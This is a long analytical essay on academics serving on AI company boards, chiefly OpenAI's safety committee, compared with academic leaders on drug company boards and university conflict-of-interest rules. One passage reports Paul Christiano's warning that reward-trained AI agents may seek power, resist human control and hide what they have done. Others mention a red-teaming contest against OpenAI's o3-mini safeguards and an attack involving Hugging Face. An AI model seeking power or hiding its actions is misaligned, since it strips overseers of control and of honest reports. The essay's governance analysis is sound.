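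That November, The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. He thought it criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised a rival's. He told colleagues it was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner defended it as an academic study of how the public can understand the intentions of those developing AI. Altman was not persuaded, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He then tried to remove her from the board, a few weeks before the crisis.

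Nothing suggests that the paper revealed confidential information. The facts in the disputed passages were already public, and its comparison of the two companies was an opinion. By Noble's reasoning, Toner was well within her rights as a director to publish it, even if it embarrassed OpenAI. She could also argue that OpenAI's mission gave her a reason to publish it, since a charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity should want governments to understand when a company's safety promises are credible.

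Altman's practical concern was reasonable, however. Readers treat a director's criticism as inside knowledge, and a government lawyer could quote it. Toner could have reduced the problem by showing her colleagues the passages on OpenAI before publication or leaving that case study to her co-authors. Either step would have been considerate but would also have given the company some influence over research about itself. The board had recruited Toner as an expert on AI policy, so it could hardly expect her to stop publishing about AI companies.

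### Christiano's statement

Christiano expressed far greater concern than Toner had, and did so on the day he joined the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In a footnote he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were personal beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

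Christiano argued that companies may soon automate AI research, and that each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, who could make the next improvement faster. OpenAI had predicted that full automation might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. He also argued that training AI agents to maximize reward could lead them to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done. He thought that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligent system built without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

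Christiano's statement is unusually frank for a director, but it is carefully worded. He based his concern about agents on "public evidence from recent incidents" and cited documents OpenAI had published. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and he asked the world to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This request helps with the problem of confidentiality because readers who follow it will not treat his presence on the board as proof that OpenAI is safe.

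Raj's report for Business Standard, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes the disclaimer in full, but its headline omits it and presents the board member's judgement about the whole industry as one about OpenAI. Altman had made a similar point about Toner's paper, that people hear a director's remarks as a judgement on her company.

Two months later, the California Attorney General's Office apparently quoted the statement in a court complaint. The complaint repeats the sentence about a meaningful risk almost in full and attributes it to "current and former employees of OpenAI". Christiano is a former employee, but the complaint does not name him, and other employees may have repeated his words. If he is the source, the attribution omits that he is now a director of one of the two defendants. The part of the complaint containing the quotation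 does not include his more damaging sentence, that OpenAI was not on track.

Christiano does not appear to have done anything wrong by publishing an opinion based on public facts. But the episode gives company lawyers a good argument for telling the next director to keep quiet. Publishing the opinion may also lead a court to expect more of Christiano, because a director who has publicly called a risk urgent cannot easily claim later that he was unaware of it. The Caremark duty therefore gives him a strong reason to make sure the committee acts.

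Christiano could also speak more easily on 9 September than he will be able to later, because he had only just joined. If he raised his three-year estimate from 15% to 30% next spring, readers would wonder what he had seen at OpenAI, and he might be unable to tell them. If he never updates it publicly, people may go on quoting a number he no longer believes.

### Kolter in court and in public

Kolter made his most informative known statements about the committee under oath in May 2026, as a witness for OpenAI. Confidential information belongs to the organisation, not the director, so OpenAI can permit its disclosure, and a court can order it. His testimony shows that he could describe some of the committee's work without naming a model or revealing a security weakness.

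Kolter does not seem to have commented publicly on the Hugging Face attack or on OpenAI's later pauses in training. Confidentiality explains only part of this. He could not describe private briefings without OpenAI's consent, but he could have discussed the technical account the company published in August, as any other professor of machine learning could. The subject is close to his research, so his opinion would have been more useful than most.

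He may have had good reasons to say nothing. During the summer his committee was overseeing OpenAI's review of the attack, and a chair who announced his conclusions early would have damaged the review. Since 16 November the foundation has also been a defendant in California's lawsuit, and lawyers routinely advise directors not to discuss a pending case. Outsiders cannot tell from his silence whether he was satisfied with OpenAI's response. He might have agreed with every decision, or objected strongly and decided he could achieve more in private.

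### Speaking after leaving the board

A former director no longer has to promote the organisation's interests, but she still may not misuse its confidential information, and any agreement she signed may continue to bind her. Toner and Tasha McCauley spoke much more freely after they left. Their Economist article appeared in May 2024, and in a podcast that month Toner gave the example about ChatGPT's launch that jurors heard two years later.

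These disclosures were about how Altman treated his board, not about OpenAI's technology or business plans, and OpenAI does not appear to have taken legal action over them. The two women also had less to lose than many former employees because, as independent directors, they held no equity in the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, a practice OpenAI then dropped.

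Toner has remained a prominent commentator on AI and by September 2025 was interim executive director of CSET. She can now say what she thinks of OpenAI's decisions, but she has to rely on public information. Former directors may also speak too late to affect events. Toner and McCauley's article came out six months after the employees it might have influenced were deciding whether to follow Altman out of the company.

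### What the public loses and gains

The public usually loses little when one expert stops commenting on one company. Many other academics could comment on the Hugging Face attack, for example. The loss is greater if companies recruit a large share of a small field. It may also include the expert's views on competitors, because readers will suspect an OpenAI director who criticises Anthropic of helping his own company. Toner had the opposite problem, since Altman objected partly to her praise for Anthropic.

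In return for a professor giving up the freedom to criticise, the public may get better decisions. An outside critic could have called for a model to be delayed in 2025 without knowing that a test result was missing. Kolter could ask for the result and hold up the launch until it arrived. If his committee prevented even one serious accident, that would do more good than many interviews. The exchange seems worthwhile when the expert has real power and uses it, but some advisers give up the same freedom for a seat without power and get much less in return.

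But confidentiality also keeps the public from judging whether the exchange was worthwhile. Without OpenAI's consent or a court order, Kolter can't point to a danger he averted, and the public can't tell a successful committee from an idle one. The organisation should therefore publish more about its oversight, so that the public relies less on individual directors taking the risk of speaking out.

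### Publishing dissents

A board could publish dissenting votes, as the US Federal Reserve does. Its interest-rate committee names the members who voted against a decision and briefly gives their reasons, then releases fuller minutes three weeks later and transcripts after about five years. OpenAI's safety committee could announce how its members voted after each major release, and give their reasons once the security problem had been fixed. Directors might vote to please the public if their votes were published, or managers might share fewer doubts with them. Delaying the reasons would reduce the second problem more than the first.

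US securities rules already require something similar when a director resigns. If a listed company's director leaves over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose the disagreement and file any letter the director writes about it. Once OpenAI Group or Anthropic lists its shares, this rule should cover its directors. It would not cover Anthropic's trustees, or Kolter and Christiano, who are not directors of OpenAI Group. The people with the clearest safety roles would therefore lack a protection that the companies' directors had. Both organisations could voluntarily apply the rule to everyone who oversees safety.

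### Regular committee reports

The audit committees of listed American companies publish a short annual report, under their members' names, confirming that they have discussed the accounts with management and the auditors. A safety committee could do the same for each major model. Its report could state whether members received the full test results, whether they asked for more safeguards or time, and whether they approved the release. This would put an academic's name to specific claims, giving her good reason to check them before signing.

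Such a report would also be easier for a director to defend than an interview. She would not have to decide alone what was confidential, and the company could not accuse her of seeking publicity. But a report can become formulaic if its authors only confirm that they followed the correct process, so it would need at least one fact that varied from model to model, such as the length of any delay.

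### Agreeing on the right to speak

A professor has the most bargaining power before she joins, when the company wants her name. Teno's case shows how much the documents a director signs at that point can matter. The professor could ask for written confirmation that she may keep publishing research based on public information, including research critical of the company, and that she may say publicly that she voted against a decision or resigned over safety. In return, the company could ask to check her text for security risks, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks so that it could not use the check to stop publication.

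She could also ask for an explicit right to raise safety concerns with the attorneys general in confidence, even when nobody has broken the law. This would fill a gap, because the restructuring agreement with California does not require meetings with the safety committee. The right would have been most useful before the state sued. Now that the foundation is a defendant, professional rules generally bar the state's lawyers from discussing the case with the foundation's directors unless the foundation's lawyers agree.

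## What did medicine learn from academics on drug company boards?

Deans, professors and hospital chiefs sat on the boards of drug companies long before OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter. Doctors who study conflicts of interest have counted these directors and worked out what the companies paid them. The debate that followed was mostly about whether people who ran hospitals or medical schools could be loyal to a company while leading an institution that bought, tested and prescribed its products.

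### The two main counts

In April 2014, Timothy Anderson, Walid Gellad and two colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published a study in the medical journal JAMA on drug company directors who also held leadership positions at American academic medical centres, which combine hospitals with a medical school. According to UPMC (2014), the health system linked to the university, they used company websites and stock-market filings to check the boards of the world's 50 largest drug companies by 2012 prescription sales. They excluded three private companies that published too little information. Of the other 47, 19 (40%) had at least one such director, including 16 of the 17 US companies.

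Eighteen directors, about 3% of the total, held 21 clinical or administrative posts of this kind between them: two university presidencies, six deanships, six executive posts at hospitals or health systems, and seven posts as department chair or head of a centre. The companies paid them an average of $312,564 for the year.

The 40% figure probably uses a broader definition of leadership than the count of 18 directors does. ProPublica, the investigative news outlet, reported that 41 directors held leadership positions, and that six of them were drug company executives. *Study: 19 of 50 Largest Pharma Companies Have AMC Leaders on Boards*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains that the larger number includes people with a seat on a hospital's board. Eighteen people could cover 19 companies only if at least one of them served on two boards. Some of the 19 companies may therefore have had no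 dean or hospital chief on their boards.

Anderson, Gellad and Chester Good followed in September 2015 with a much larger study in the BMJ, a British medical journal. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, reprinted the abstract and retitled it *Academic leaders corrupting themselves in the medical-industrial complex*. The researchers examined healthcare companies listed on the two main US stock exchanges in 2013, including equipment makers and companies that provide care. Of the 442 companies with usable information, out of 446, 180 (41%) had at least one director with an academic affiliation.

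The 279 affiliated directors made up about 8% of the 3,434 directors in the sample. They were 73 leaders, 121 professors and 85 trustees of universities or hospitals. Their 85 institutions included 19 of the 20 medical schools with the most federal research funding. These directors received a median of $193,000 a year and held a median of 50,699 shares in the company.

The two percentages are close by coincidence. The JAMA study covered leaders at very large companies, while the BMJ study covered companies of all sizes and anyone with an academic title. The BMJ figure also counts trustees, many of whom are presumably business people. Without trustees, leaders and professors made up less than 6% of all directors. The pay figures are not directly comparable either, because the JAMA figure is a mean, which a few very large payments can raise, and the BMJ figure is a median.

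An earlier count, *Selling them the rope* (Poses, Smith and colleagues, 2007), found 198 people from American medical schools on the boards of 164 healthcare companies in 2005. Nobody seems to have repeated any of these studies on the same basis since 2015, and the 40% figure describes boards in 2012. The closest later count is a press review from November 2018, Dunn's *Who are the 22 pharma board members who also lead healthcare nonprofits?*, which covered 19 drug companies worth at least $35 billion each. Twelve had a director who also led a healthcare nonprofit. That is a higher share than in 2012, but Dunn used a different sample and counted heads of research institutes, so the difference does not show that the practice had grown. A 2026 review, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, still relies on the two Pittsburgh studies and a 2009 investigation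 of medical school deans.

### Why a directorship is a sharper conflict than a grant

A professor with a research grant or consulting fee from a company has a financial reason to favour it. A director also has a legal duty to advance the company's interests, and usually receives part of her pay in stock, so she gains when the company does well. Anderson and his colleagues gave both as reasons to treat directors separately from consultants. In 2015 US law required drug companies to report nearly all their payments to doctors, but it did not explicitly require them to list directors' fees separately.

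The conflict becomes more serious when the director runs a hospital. A researcher with a grant might bias one study, but a hospital president can influence what the hospital buys, which trials it hosts and whom it promotes. *Boston's hospital chiefs moonlight on corporate boards*, a Boston Globe investigation by Kowalczyk, Ryley and colleagues (2021), reported that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston paid the device maker Medtronic $19 million in 2018, while the hospital's president, Elizabeth Nabel, sat on Medtronic's board. The reporters did not claim that Nabel had steered business to Medtronic. The hospital's trustees had barred her from anything involving Medtronic's products, which left the hospital's most senior executive unable to take part in decisions about a major supplier.

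*A Framework for Assessing the Permissibility of Academic Leaders' Outside Activities* (McCoy, Gaines and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dean who serves on a drug company's board without pay still has legal duties to two organisations. Disclosure does not solve this problem, because both duties remain. Recusal can help, but it stops leaders from doing part of their job. Laurie Glimcher, chief executive of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, was also a director of GlaxoSmithKline. The institute told her not to oversee or discuss 10 clinical trials and 14 research and licensing agreements with the company, so other people had to take over that work.

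McCoy and his co-authors want a committee of the institution's trustees to approve such seats case by case. The committee would first ask how closely the company's interests relate to the institution's, and whether the seat is likely to substantially benefit the institution or society. If so, it would identify the risks and decide whether the institution could manage them at a reasonable cost.

They test the method on the chair of a department of medicine who is offered $150,000 a year to join a drug company's board. They conclude that the committee should not allow this unless the chair can show exceptional benefits, which they think unlikely. They are more lenient towards a cancer specialist who wants to join the scientific advisory board of a start-up developing a treatment from his laboratory. He owns shares in the start-up, but an adviser has no fiduciary duty to it, and nobody else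 at the institution knows the technology as well.

### Partners HealthCare limits directors' pay

Partners HealthCare, the parent of Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General Hospital, tried to let its leaders keep their outside directorships but give up most of the pay. According to Kowalczyk and colleagues, from 1 January 2010 hospital presidents and other senior leaders could not accept stock for serving on outside boards and could take at most $5,000 in cash for each day of meetings. The rules came from a 30-member commission that Partners had set up after a series of scandals over drug companies' payments to doctors.

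Partners dropped these limits three years later. Officials said that other medical centres had not followed its example and that its own top doctors were demanding more flexibility. Partners kept its restrictions on free meals and paid talks, which mainly affected ordinary doctors.

Nabel joined Medtronic's board almost a year after the repeal, and the board of the biotechnology company Moderna in 2015. In 2019, the two companies gave her nearly $900,000 in cash, stock and options for what the hospital described as about 18 days of meetings. Under the old rules she could have received about $90,000 and no stock.

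In 2020 researchers at Nabel's hospital were helping to lead the trial of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. She left Moderna's board that July, after a Globe reporter asked the hospital how it was managing the conflict of interest. She sold about $8.5 million of Moderna stock that year, before the trial ended. She told the Globe that she had used the money for charitable donations, but would not say how much she had given or to whom. In March 2021, after stepping down as the hospital's president, she rejoined Moderna's board.

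A hospital that limits its leaders' outside board seats may fear losing them to hospitals that don't. McCoy and colleagues accept that this pressure would ease if every health system adopted the same rules, but they doubt that it is as strong as hospitals claim. The Globe's figures support their doubt. In early 2021, five of the seven heads of Boston's major teaching hospitals were directors of listed companies, compared with eight of 120 at large hospitals elsewhere. None of the 13 New York hospitals in the sample had a chief on such a board, yet they had evidently still been able to fill the job.

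### Memorial Sloan Kettering bans its executives from boards

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, changed its rules after a scandal that began with undisclosed payments. In September 2018 The New York Times and ProPublica reported that its chief medical officer, José Baselga, had received millions of dollars from drug and healthcare companies and failed to disclose the payments in dozens of journal articles. He resigned within days, and left the boards of the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and the equipment maker Varian.

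Attention then moved to the centre's other business ties. ProPublica's *Memorial Sloan Kettering Curbs Executives’ Ties to Industry After Conflict-of-Interest Scandals* describes an exclusive agreement that gave an AI start-up, Paige.AI, access to images of 25 million patient tissue slides. The start-up's founders included a member of the centre's executive board and the chair of its pathology department. The centre's chief executive, Craig Thompson, sat on the board of Merck, which makes the cancer drug Keytruda and had paid him about $300,000 in 2017. On 1 October some of the centre's doctors called for a vote of no confidence in him. The vote never took place, but on 2 October he resigned from the boards of Merck and Charles River Laboratories.

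On 11 January 2019, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSKCC) barred its top executives from the boards of drug and healthcare companies. BioCentury's *MSKCC says senior execs may not hold industry board seats* (2019) reports that the ban also covered companies formed to develop the centre's own discoveries. Under a separate rule, employees who represented the centre on a company's board could not accept personal payment, such as stock. Members of the centre's board could no longer invest in start-ups the centre had helped to found.

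The ban did not cover ordinary professors. Nine of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors and researchers still sat on the boards of listed companies when it announced the new rules, down from 12 when the scandal broke. A task force was still considering what to do about them. The centre now publishes its faculty members' financial interests and links with outside organisations.

The centre also hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which read 25,000 documents and interviewed 36 people. Advisory Board (2019) reports that one of its lawyers told staff at a meeting that the firm had found several cases of "serious noncompliance" with the conflict-of-interest policies. The centre would not release the findings, and the public heard about them only because reporters obtained a recording of the meeting. OpenAI's board made a similar choice in 2024, when it published a summary of WilmerHale's review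 but not the report.

Gellad, who had worked on both Pittsburgh studies, called the ban a "watershed moment". The ban seems to have had less influence than he hoped. Dana-Farber was among the cancer centres reconsidering their policies in January 2019, but more than two years later Glimcher was still a director of GlaxoSmithKline. By then Baselga had gone to run a new cancer unit at the drug company AstraZeneca. A ban on outside directorships cannot stop a leader from resigning and joining a company full-time, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did when he left Anthropic's trust.

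### The case for having doctors on boards

Hospital trustees argued that medicine benefits when its leaders understand industry. Josh Bekenstein, who chaired Dana-Farber's trustees, said Glimcher's directorships let her speak for patients and cancer researchers and gave her insight into how laboratory discoveries become drugs. Scott Sperling, the chair of Mass General Brigham, Partners' successor, thought seeing companies from the inside made hospital leaders better at their jobs. Both men were senior private equity executives, so they may have found such arrangements more natural than many doctors did.

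Monica Bertagnolli, a cancer surgeon who sat on two boards, made a more practical argument in defence of the directorships, that a doctor who treats patients can help a company decide whether to combine a new drug with another, which patients might benefit and how to test it. Anderson, lead author on both studies, also accepted that the directorships were legal and could do some good.

The evidence for these benefits is thin. *Addressing the consequences of the corporatization of reproductive medicine* (2024) notes that the American Medical Association has encouraged doctors to join boards, citing better business results and better care. But the paper also cites researchers who find the evidence on hospital boards mixed. Hospital boards oversee patient care directly, so even good results there would be weak evidence about drug company boards.

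McCoy and colleagues describe much of the support for academic leaders' outside roles as speculative and anecdotal. They know of no evidence, for example, that an academic leader on the board has influenced a drug company's prices. They also suggest that a company could often get the same knowledge from a consultant, a scientific adviser or a less senior doctor. This is a good answer to Bertagnolli, whose questions about testing a drug don't require a vote on the company's strategy. But it doesn't answer Bekenstein as well, because a company can ignore an adviser who speaks up for patients more easily than it can ignore a director.

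### What the studies cannot show

The JAMA and BMJ studies counted ties and pay in a single year. They did not measure whether hospitals bought more from companies whose boards their leaders had joined, or whether patients received worse treatment. They also did not measure the benefits that trustees claimed.

Individual cases don't fill this gap. Robert Alpern, the dean of Yale's medical school, joined the board of the drug company AbbVie in 2013, and the next year AbbVie agreed to pay the school $14.5 million for research over five years, according to Dunn. His directorship may have helped bring about the deal, or AbbVie may have chosen both the dean and the school because Yale was strong in areas that interested the company. A Yale spokesperson said that Alpern would recuse himself from any decision affecting AbbVie.

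A study of harm would have to follow hospitals over time. Researchers could compare a hospital's purchases, prescriptions and trial agreements before and after its president joined a company's board, and check whether similar hospitals without such a tie changed in the same way. Without such studies, the case for a ban depends mainly on the conflicting duties, the time a directorship takes and the risk to public trust. These may be enough reason to restrict hospital chiefs, whose institutions can get most of the benefits in other ways, but they don't prove that academic directors have harmed patients.

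### How far the lessons apply to AI companies

Drug companies face outside checks that AI companies do not. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed clinical trials of its safety and effectiveness. This review makes it harder for a director with a conflict of interest to help put a dangerous drug on the market, though it does not stop a hospital from buying too much from a drug company that has the hospital's president on its board. The US government's tests of frontier AI models are voluntary, so OpenAI's safety committee may be the last body outside management that can stop a release. If its members are too close to the company, that matters more than it would at a drug company.

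Drug trials also need approval from a hospital's independent institutional review board before any patient takes part. Members of Brigham's review board were upset when they learned that Nabel had joined Medtronic, and the trustees then required the hospital to disclose her position to patients considering trials of Medtronic's products. AI companies have no equivalent duty to the people their experiments might affect, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking evaluation.

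Kolter's university post also differs from the ones that caused most concern in medicine, because he does not run a hospital that buys OpenAI's products or tests them on patients. But he heads a department, like the chair in McCoy's example, and his department teaches and studies the technology that OpenAI sells. A bias towards OpenAI could affect whom the department hires or which research it encourages. This is a real risk to scholarship, though less direct than the risk to a patient whose hospital chooses the wrong drug.

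Kolter's legal duties conflict less than Glimcher's or Nabel's did. An ordinary drug company's directors must serve its shareholders, who may gain from a higher price or a quicker launch. As a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, Kolter must serve its mission of benefiting humanity, and his committee exists partly to hold back products that could earn OpenAI money. The medical argument against dual loyalties is therefore weak in his case. It would be much stronger against a professor who had no special safety role and joined the board of a listed AI company. Anthropic's trustees are in between, since they must also weigh the company's profits.

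Anthropic forbids its trustees to own its shares, which is one of the ideas Partners abandoned. But it has not limited their cash pay in the same way. A trustee's $400,000 a year is more than drug companies paid academic leaders on average in 2012, though probably not after adjusting for inflation.

McCoy's advice to prefer an advisory role over a directorship also makes less sense for AI safety. A drug company mostly wants a doctor's knowledge, which an adviser can provide without taking on a duty to shareholders. An AI company's safety committee needs both knowledge and the authority to delay a model that managers want to release. If Kolter became an adviser to avoid a conflict of interest, he would lose that authority.

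## What do universities allow their professors to do?

Carnegie Mellon, Georgetown, Stanford, Harvard and the University of California all let professors take outside roles, typically for up to about a day a week. They differ more on whether a professor must ask permission before joining a board, and on whether the company may then pay for her research.

Besides conflicts of interest, their policies deal with conflicts of commitment, which arise when outside work takes too much of a professor's time.

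### Asking permission

Stanford is one of the stricter universities. Its *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* requires professors to get approval before joining a board of directors or a scientific advisory board. A full-time professor may not manage an outside company, even on sabbatical. If Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had returned to a full-time post at Stanford, he could have asked to keep his seat on Anthropic's trust, but he would normally have needed a leave of absence to become an Anthropic executive.

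Stanford exempts "professional service" from its approval requirement and its limit on hours. This service includes work for American charities that pay no more than a modest honorarium, so an unpaid director of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity, might qualify. But the foundation's safety committee can stop a product worth billions of dollars, so the exemption is less suitable for this role than for helping to run a food bank.

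Carnegie Mellon University relies mainly on disclosure. Its *Conflict of Interest/Commitment Policy* (1988, last revised in 2012) tells professors to report possible conflicts to their dean or department head before taking outside work. It calls professors "the first and most important line of defense" and rejects a quasi-judicial system for monitoring them. The university's *Disclosure of Outside Activities* (2023) also requires researchers to record any new board seat in an online system within 30 days. Individual departments may add their own requirements.

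Georgetown requires full-time faculty to disclose all outside professional activities and get approval for significant managerial or executive roles. The university's *Disclosure of Outside Professional Activities by Full Time Faculty* lists "director" among the titles that carry fiduciary responsibility, so a board seat may need approval too, but the wording is unclear. It is also uncertain whether Helen Toner, as director of strategy at a Georgetown research centre, would have counted as full-time faculty.

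The University of California sorts outside work into three categories. Professors need approval for Category I work and must report work in Categories I and II, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities*. An ordinary directorship appears to belong in Category II.

Harvard University's *What to Include* (2025) requires faculty to disclose significant financial interests and outside professional commitments. Christopher Stubbs's paid seat on Anthropic's trust seems to count as both. Harvard Medical School also requires the department head's approval for outside work, but that rule does not apply to Stubbs, who is a physicist.

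| University | Before a professor joins a board | Time allowed for outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Disclosure of possible conflicts | Average of one day a week |
| Georgetown | Disclosure; possibly approval | Average of eight hours a week |
| Stanford | Approval, except for professional service | 13 days a quarter |
| Harvard | Disclosure; approval at the medical school | One day a week at the medical school |
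| University of California | Reporting; apparently no approval | 39 days a year, or 48 for those on year-round appointments |

Universities with similar-looking limits count consulting time differently. Georgetown includes evenings and weekends. Carnegie Mellon University's *Consulting by Faculty* (1990) refers to a day "of university time", which suggests that reading board papers on a Sunday would not count. Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* treats ten hours of consulting as a day and allows the university to reclaim salary from a professor who exceeds the limit.

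### Research money, students and the university's name

The faculty policies of Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Georgetown do not cap what a company may pay a professor. However, Stanford's *Tips for Managing Your Outside Professional Activities* tells professors to disclose any stake in a private company related to their research, whatever its value. They also need approval before acquiring 5% or more of a company related to their university work.

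Universities differ most sharply on research funding. Carnegie Mellon University's *Guidance for Consulting* says a company may fund the laboratory of a professor who consults for it, if her department approves. Stanford normally forbids this when the company is private. It is more lenient towards publicly traded companies if the professor has no part in the company's decision to give the money, the research is separate from her outside work, and a written plan sets out the arrangement. A Stanford professor on the board of an AI company could therefore find it easier to take the company's research money after the company went public, although her duties as a director would be much the same.

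Stanford also bars professors from using students in their outside work, with rare exceptions that need written approval from the dean and the department chair. At the University of California, the dean must approve a student's involvement, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*. Carnegie Mellon advises professors to be careful about steering students towards work that could profit the professor. It discourages graduate students from consulting, and those who want to consult for a spin-off company need the department head's approval.

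These rules protect students from a supervisor who controls their grades, funding and references. A student may find it hard to turn down unpaid work for her supervisor's company, or to publish a result that makes the company look bad.

Georgetown professors may identify themselves by their formal titles but may not give the impression that they speak for the university. Stanford has a similar rule and also forbids companies to suggest that it endorses them. Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, published its own announcement of Zico Kolter's appointment to OpenAI's board. The announcement associates the university's reputation with his role there, though it does not endorse OpenAI's products.

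Since February 2025, Stanford professors have had to give outside organisations a standard addendum before signing an agreement with them. Under the addendum, the outside work may not restrict a professor's academic freedom or her right to publish research done at Stanford, and the addendum overrides any conflicting term in the agreement. This gives professors some of the protection they would otherwise have to negotiate themselves. But the organisation may acknowledge receiving the addendum instead of signing it, which could leave it unclear whether the organisation agreed to the terms. The addendum also does not permit a director to publish board secrets.

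### The chancellor on two boards

The University of California has stricter rules for its senior managers than for its professors. It tightened the managers' rules in 2016 because of Linda Katehi, the chancellor of its Davis campus, who had served on the board of the textbook publisher John Wiley & Sons from 2012 to 2014. Watanabe (2016), citing the Sacramento Bee, reported that Wiley gave her a total of $420,000 in pay and stock over the three years. That was close to her annual salary as chancellor.

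She then joined the board of DeVry Education Group, a for-profit education company under federal investigation. According to Higher Ed Dive, the seat paid $70,000 a year. On 4 March 2016 she said she regretted joining boards that created "appearances of conflict", had resigned from DeVry's, and would give her proceeds from Wiley stock to a scholarship fund.

According to the minutes in the University of California Regents' *Committee on Compensation* (2016), Katehi took the DeVry seat without the permission that university policy already required, so a stricter rule might not have stopped her. But the university's previous president had approved the Wiley seat. The university had followed its procedure and still allowed a chancellor to take money from a company that sells textbooks to students.

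In July 2016 the regents, who govern the university, cut the number of paid boards a senior manager could sit on from three to two. The new limit applied only to future requests, so one manager who already held three paid seats could keep them. The regents also required two people to approve each seat, added reputation and the appearance of a conflict to the criteria, and introduced a second report each year. They considered a ban excessive and thought it could make recruitment harder. Less than three years later, Memorial Sloan Kettering did ban its executives from industry boards.

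Katehi resigned that August. The Los Angeles Times later wrote that she was ousted over the board seats, but Higher Ed Dive also cited questionable spending, improper hiring and clashes with the university's leaders, so her case does not show that a chancellor can lose her job over outside directorships alone.

Paid seats seem to have become rarer under the new rules. The California Aggie's *Katehi controversy prompts decline of UC administrators seeking profitable subsidiary board positions* reports that 42 managers had approved positions worth $1.57 million in 2015. In about the first four months under the new rules, the university approved outside work for 11 managers, and only three of the positions were paid, for a total of $9,510. The newspaper compared a year's approved positions with a few months of new approvals, so the real decline was probably smaller than these figures imply.

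The rules also covered activities that worried nobody. In Los Angeles Times' *UC regents relax rules restricting paid outside jobs for chancellors* (2019), Carol Christ, the chancellor at Berkeley, said it often took two months to get approval for an unpaid speech to the Rotary Club. The regents then exempted scholarly work and most activities paying less than $2,500 a year, but kept the limit of two paid boards. The current version, University of California Regents' *Regents Policy 7707* (2016), amended in 2023, requires senior managers to do paid outside work in their own time and list paid board seats in any official biography. A board seat does not count toward the limit if the manager gives all the pay from it to charity.

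Georgetown University also has a separate rule for deans and senior executives, the *Policy on Outside Board Service for Senior Level Executives*. It requires them to get written approval in advance and generally limits them to one board seat at a listed company, large private company or large nonprofit, and three at smaller organisations. The policy does not name department heads. They have power over colleagues' jobs and students' work, but universities may treat their outside seats like those of any other professor.

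### Carnegie Mellon's rules applied to Kolter

Kolter is such a department head. When he joined OpenAI's board, Carnegie Mellon University also listed his roles at Bosch and the start-up Gray Swan. His public profile now lists him as a board member of the chipmaker Qualcomm and chief scientist at Gray Swan.

Carnegie Mellon allows professors to combine roles like Kolter's, but he must disclose each role, update his disclosures every year and report any significant change in the time a role takes. Professors normally keep their department head informed. Kolter is the head of his department, so his dean is the obvious person to review his outside work, though the policies don't say so explicitly. If he and the dean could not resolve a conflict, it would go to the president's office.

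Carnegie Mellon lets Zico Kolter spend an average of one day a week of university time on paid consulting, divided among all his outside employers. It defines consulting as work for more than a nominal fee, so his OpenAI board seat counts only if OpenAI pays him more than that. Neither OpenAI nor the university gave a figure for his pay when it announced his appointment. The OpenAI Foundation, as a tax-exempt charity, must list its directors' pay in its annual tax return, and Qualcomm, as a listed company, must publish its directors' pay each year. Gray Swan is private and does not have to disclose what it pays its directors.

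Suppose OpenAI offered to fund research in Kolter's laboratory. The university would permit this if the department approved, but he runs the department. Under the conflict policy, people should stay out of university decisions that might benefit them whenever possible, so someone else, most naturally the dean, should decide. The same applies if a graduate student wants to consult for Gray Swan and the university treats the company as a spin-off. Kolter would normally give the approval, but he has an interest in Gray Swan.

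He may make only incidental use of the university's computers and staff for outside work, unless the university is reimbursed. His consulting also must not prevent him from publishing the results of his regular research. That rule matters in his field because publishing a new way around language models' safeguards could embarrass OpenAI as well as its competitors.

The university's rules offer much less guidance on a conflict between two of Kolter's outside roles. OpenAI's January 2025 safety report for its o3-mini model describes a competition, run with Gray Swan, in which people tried to get past the model's safeguards. Kolter already chaired OpenAI's safety committee by then. If the committee reviewed those results, he was helping to judge evidence from Gray Swan, a company he advised and for which OpenAI was a potential source of income. OpenAI would have to manage this conflict under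 its own rules.

Neither OpenAI nor Carnegie Mellon appears to have published a recusal or management plan for Kolter. This is not evidence of a breach. The university shares disclosures only with officials who need them, and OpenAI disclosed his Gray Swan role when it appointed him. Until Paul Christiano joined, Kolter was the committee's only outside AI safety specialist, so a recusal could have deprived it of that expertise. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by stating whether it pays Gray Swan and who on the committee reviews Gray Swan's results.

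### What the university has no reason to check

A professor could satisfy every university rule and still be a poor director. A dean reviewing Kolter's outside work would ask whether he teaches his classes, treats his students fairly and keeps his research honest, but would have no reason to ask whether he reads OpenAI's test results carefully or votes wisely. The dean probably could not find out anyway, because the committee's work is confidential.

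The time limit may even make oversight harder. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the public's interest in Kolter giving OpenAI's review as many days as it needed conflicted with his university's interest in keeping him to about one day a week. Stanford partly addresses this problem by letting professors average their consulting days over the academic year and by lifting the limit during unpaid leave. A professor who chairs a safety committee could arrange in advance to take such leave if the company had a serious accident.

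Universities also do little to keep experts' opinions available to the public. Stanford's addendum protects research that a professor wants to publish, but no university in this group requires her to keep commenting on the company she serves. She breaks no university rule if she decides that silence is the safest way to respect her duty of confidentiality.

### Christiano's announced recusal

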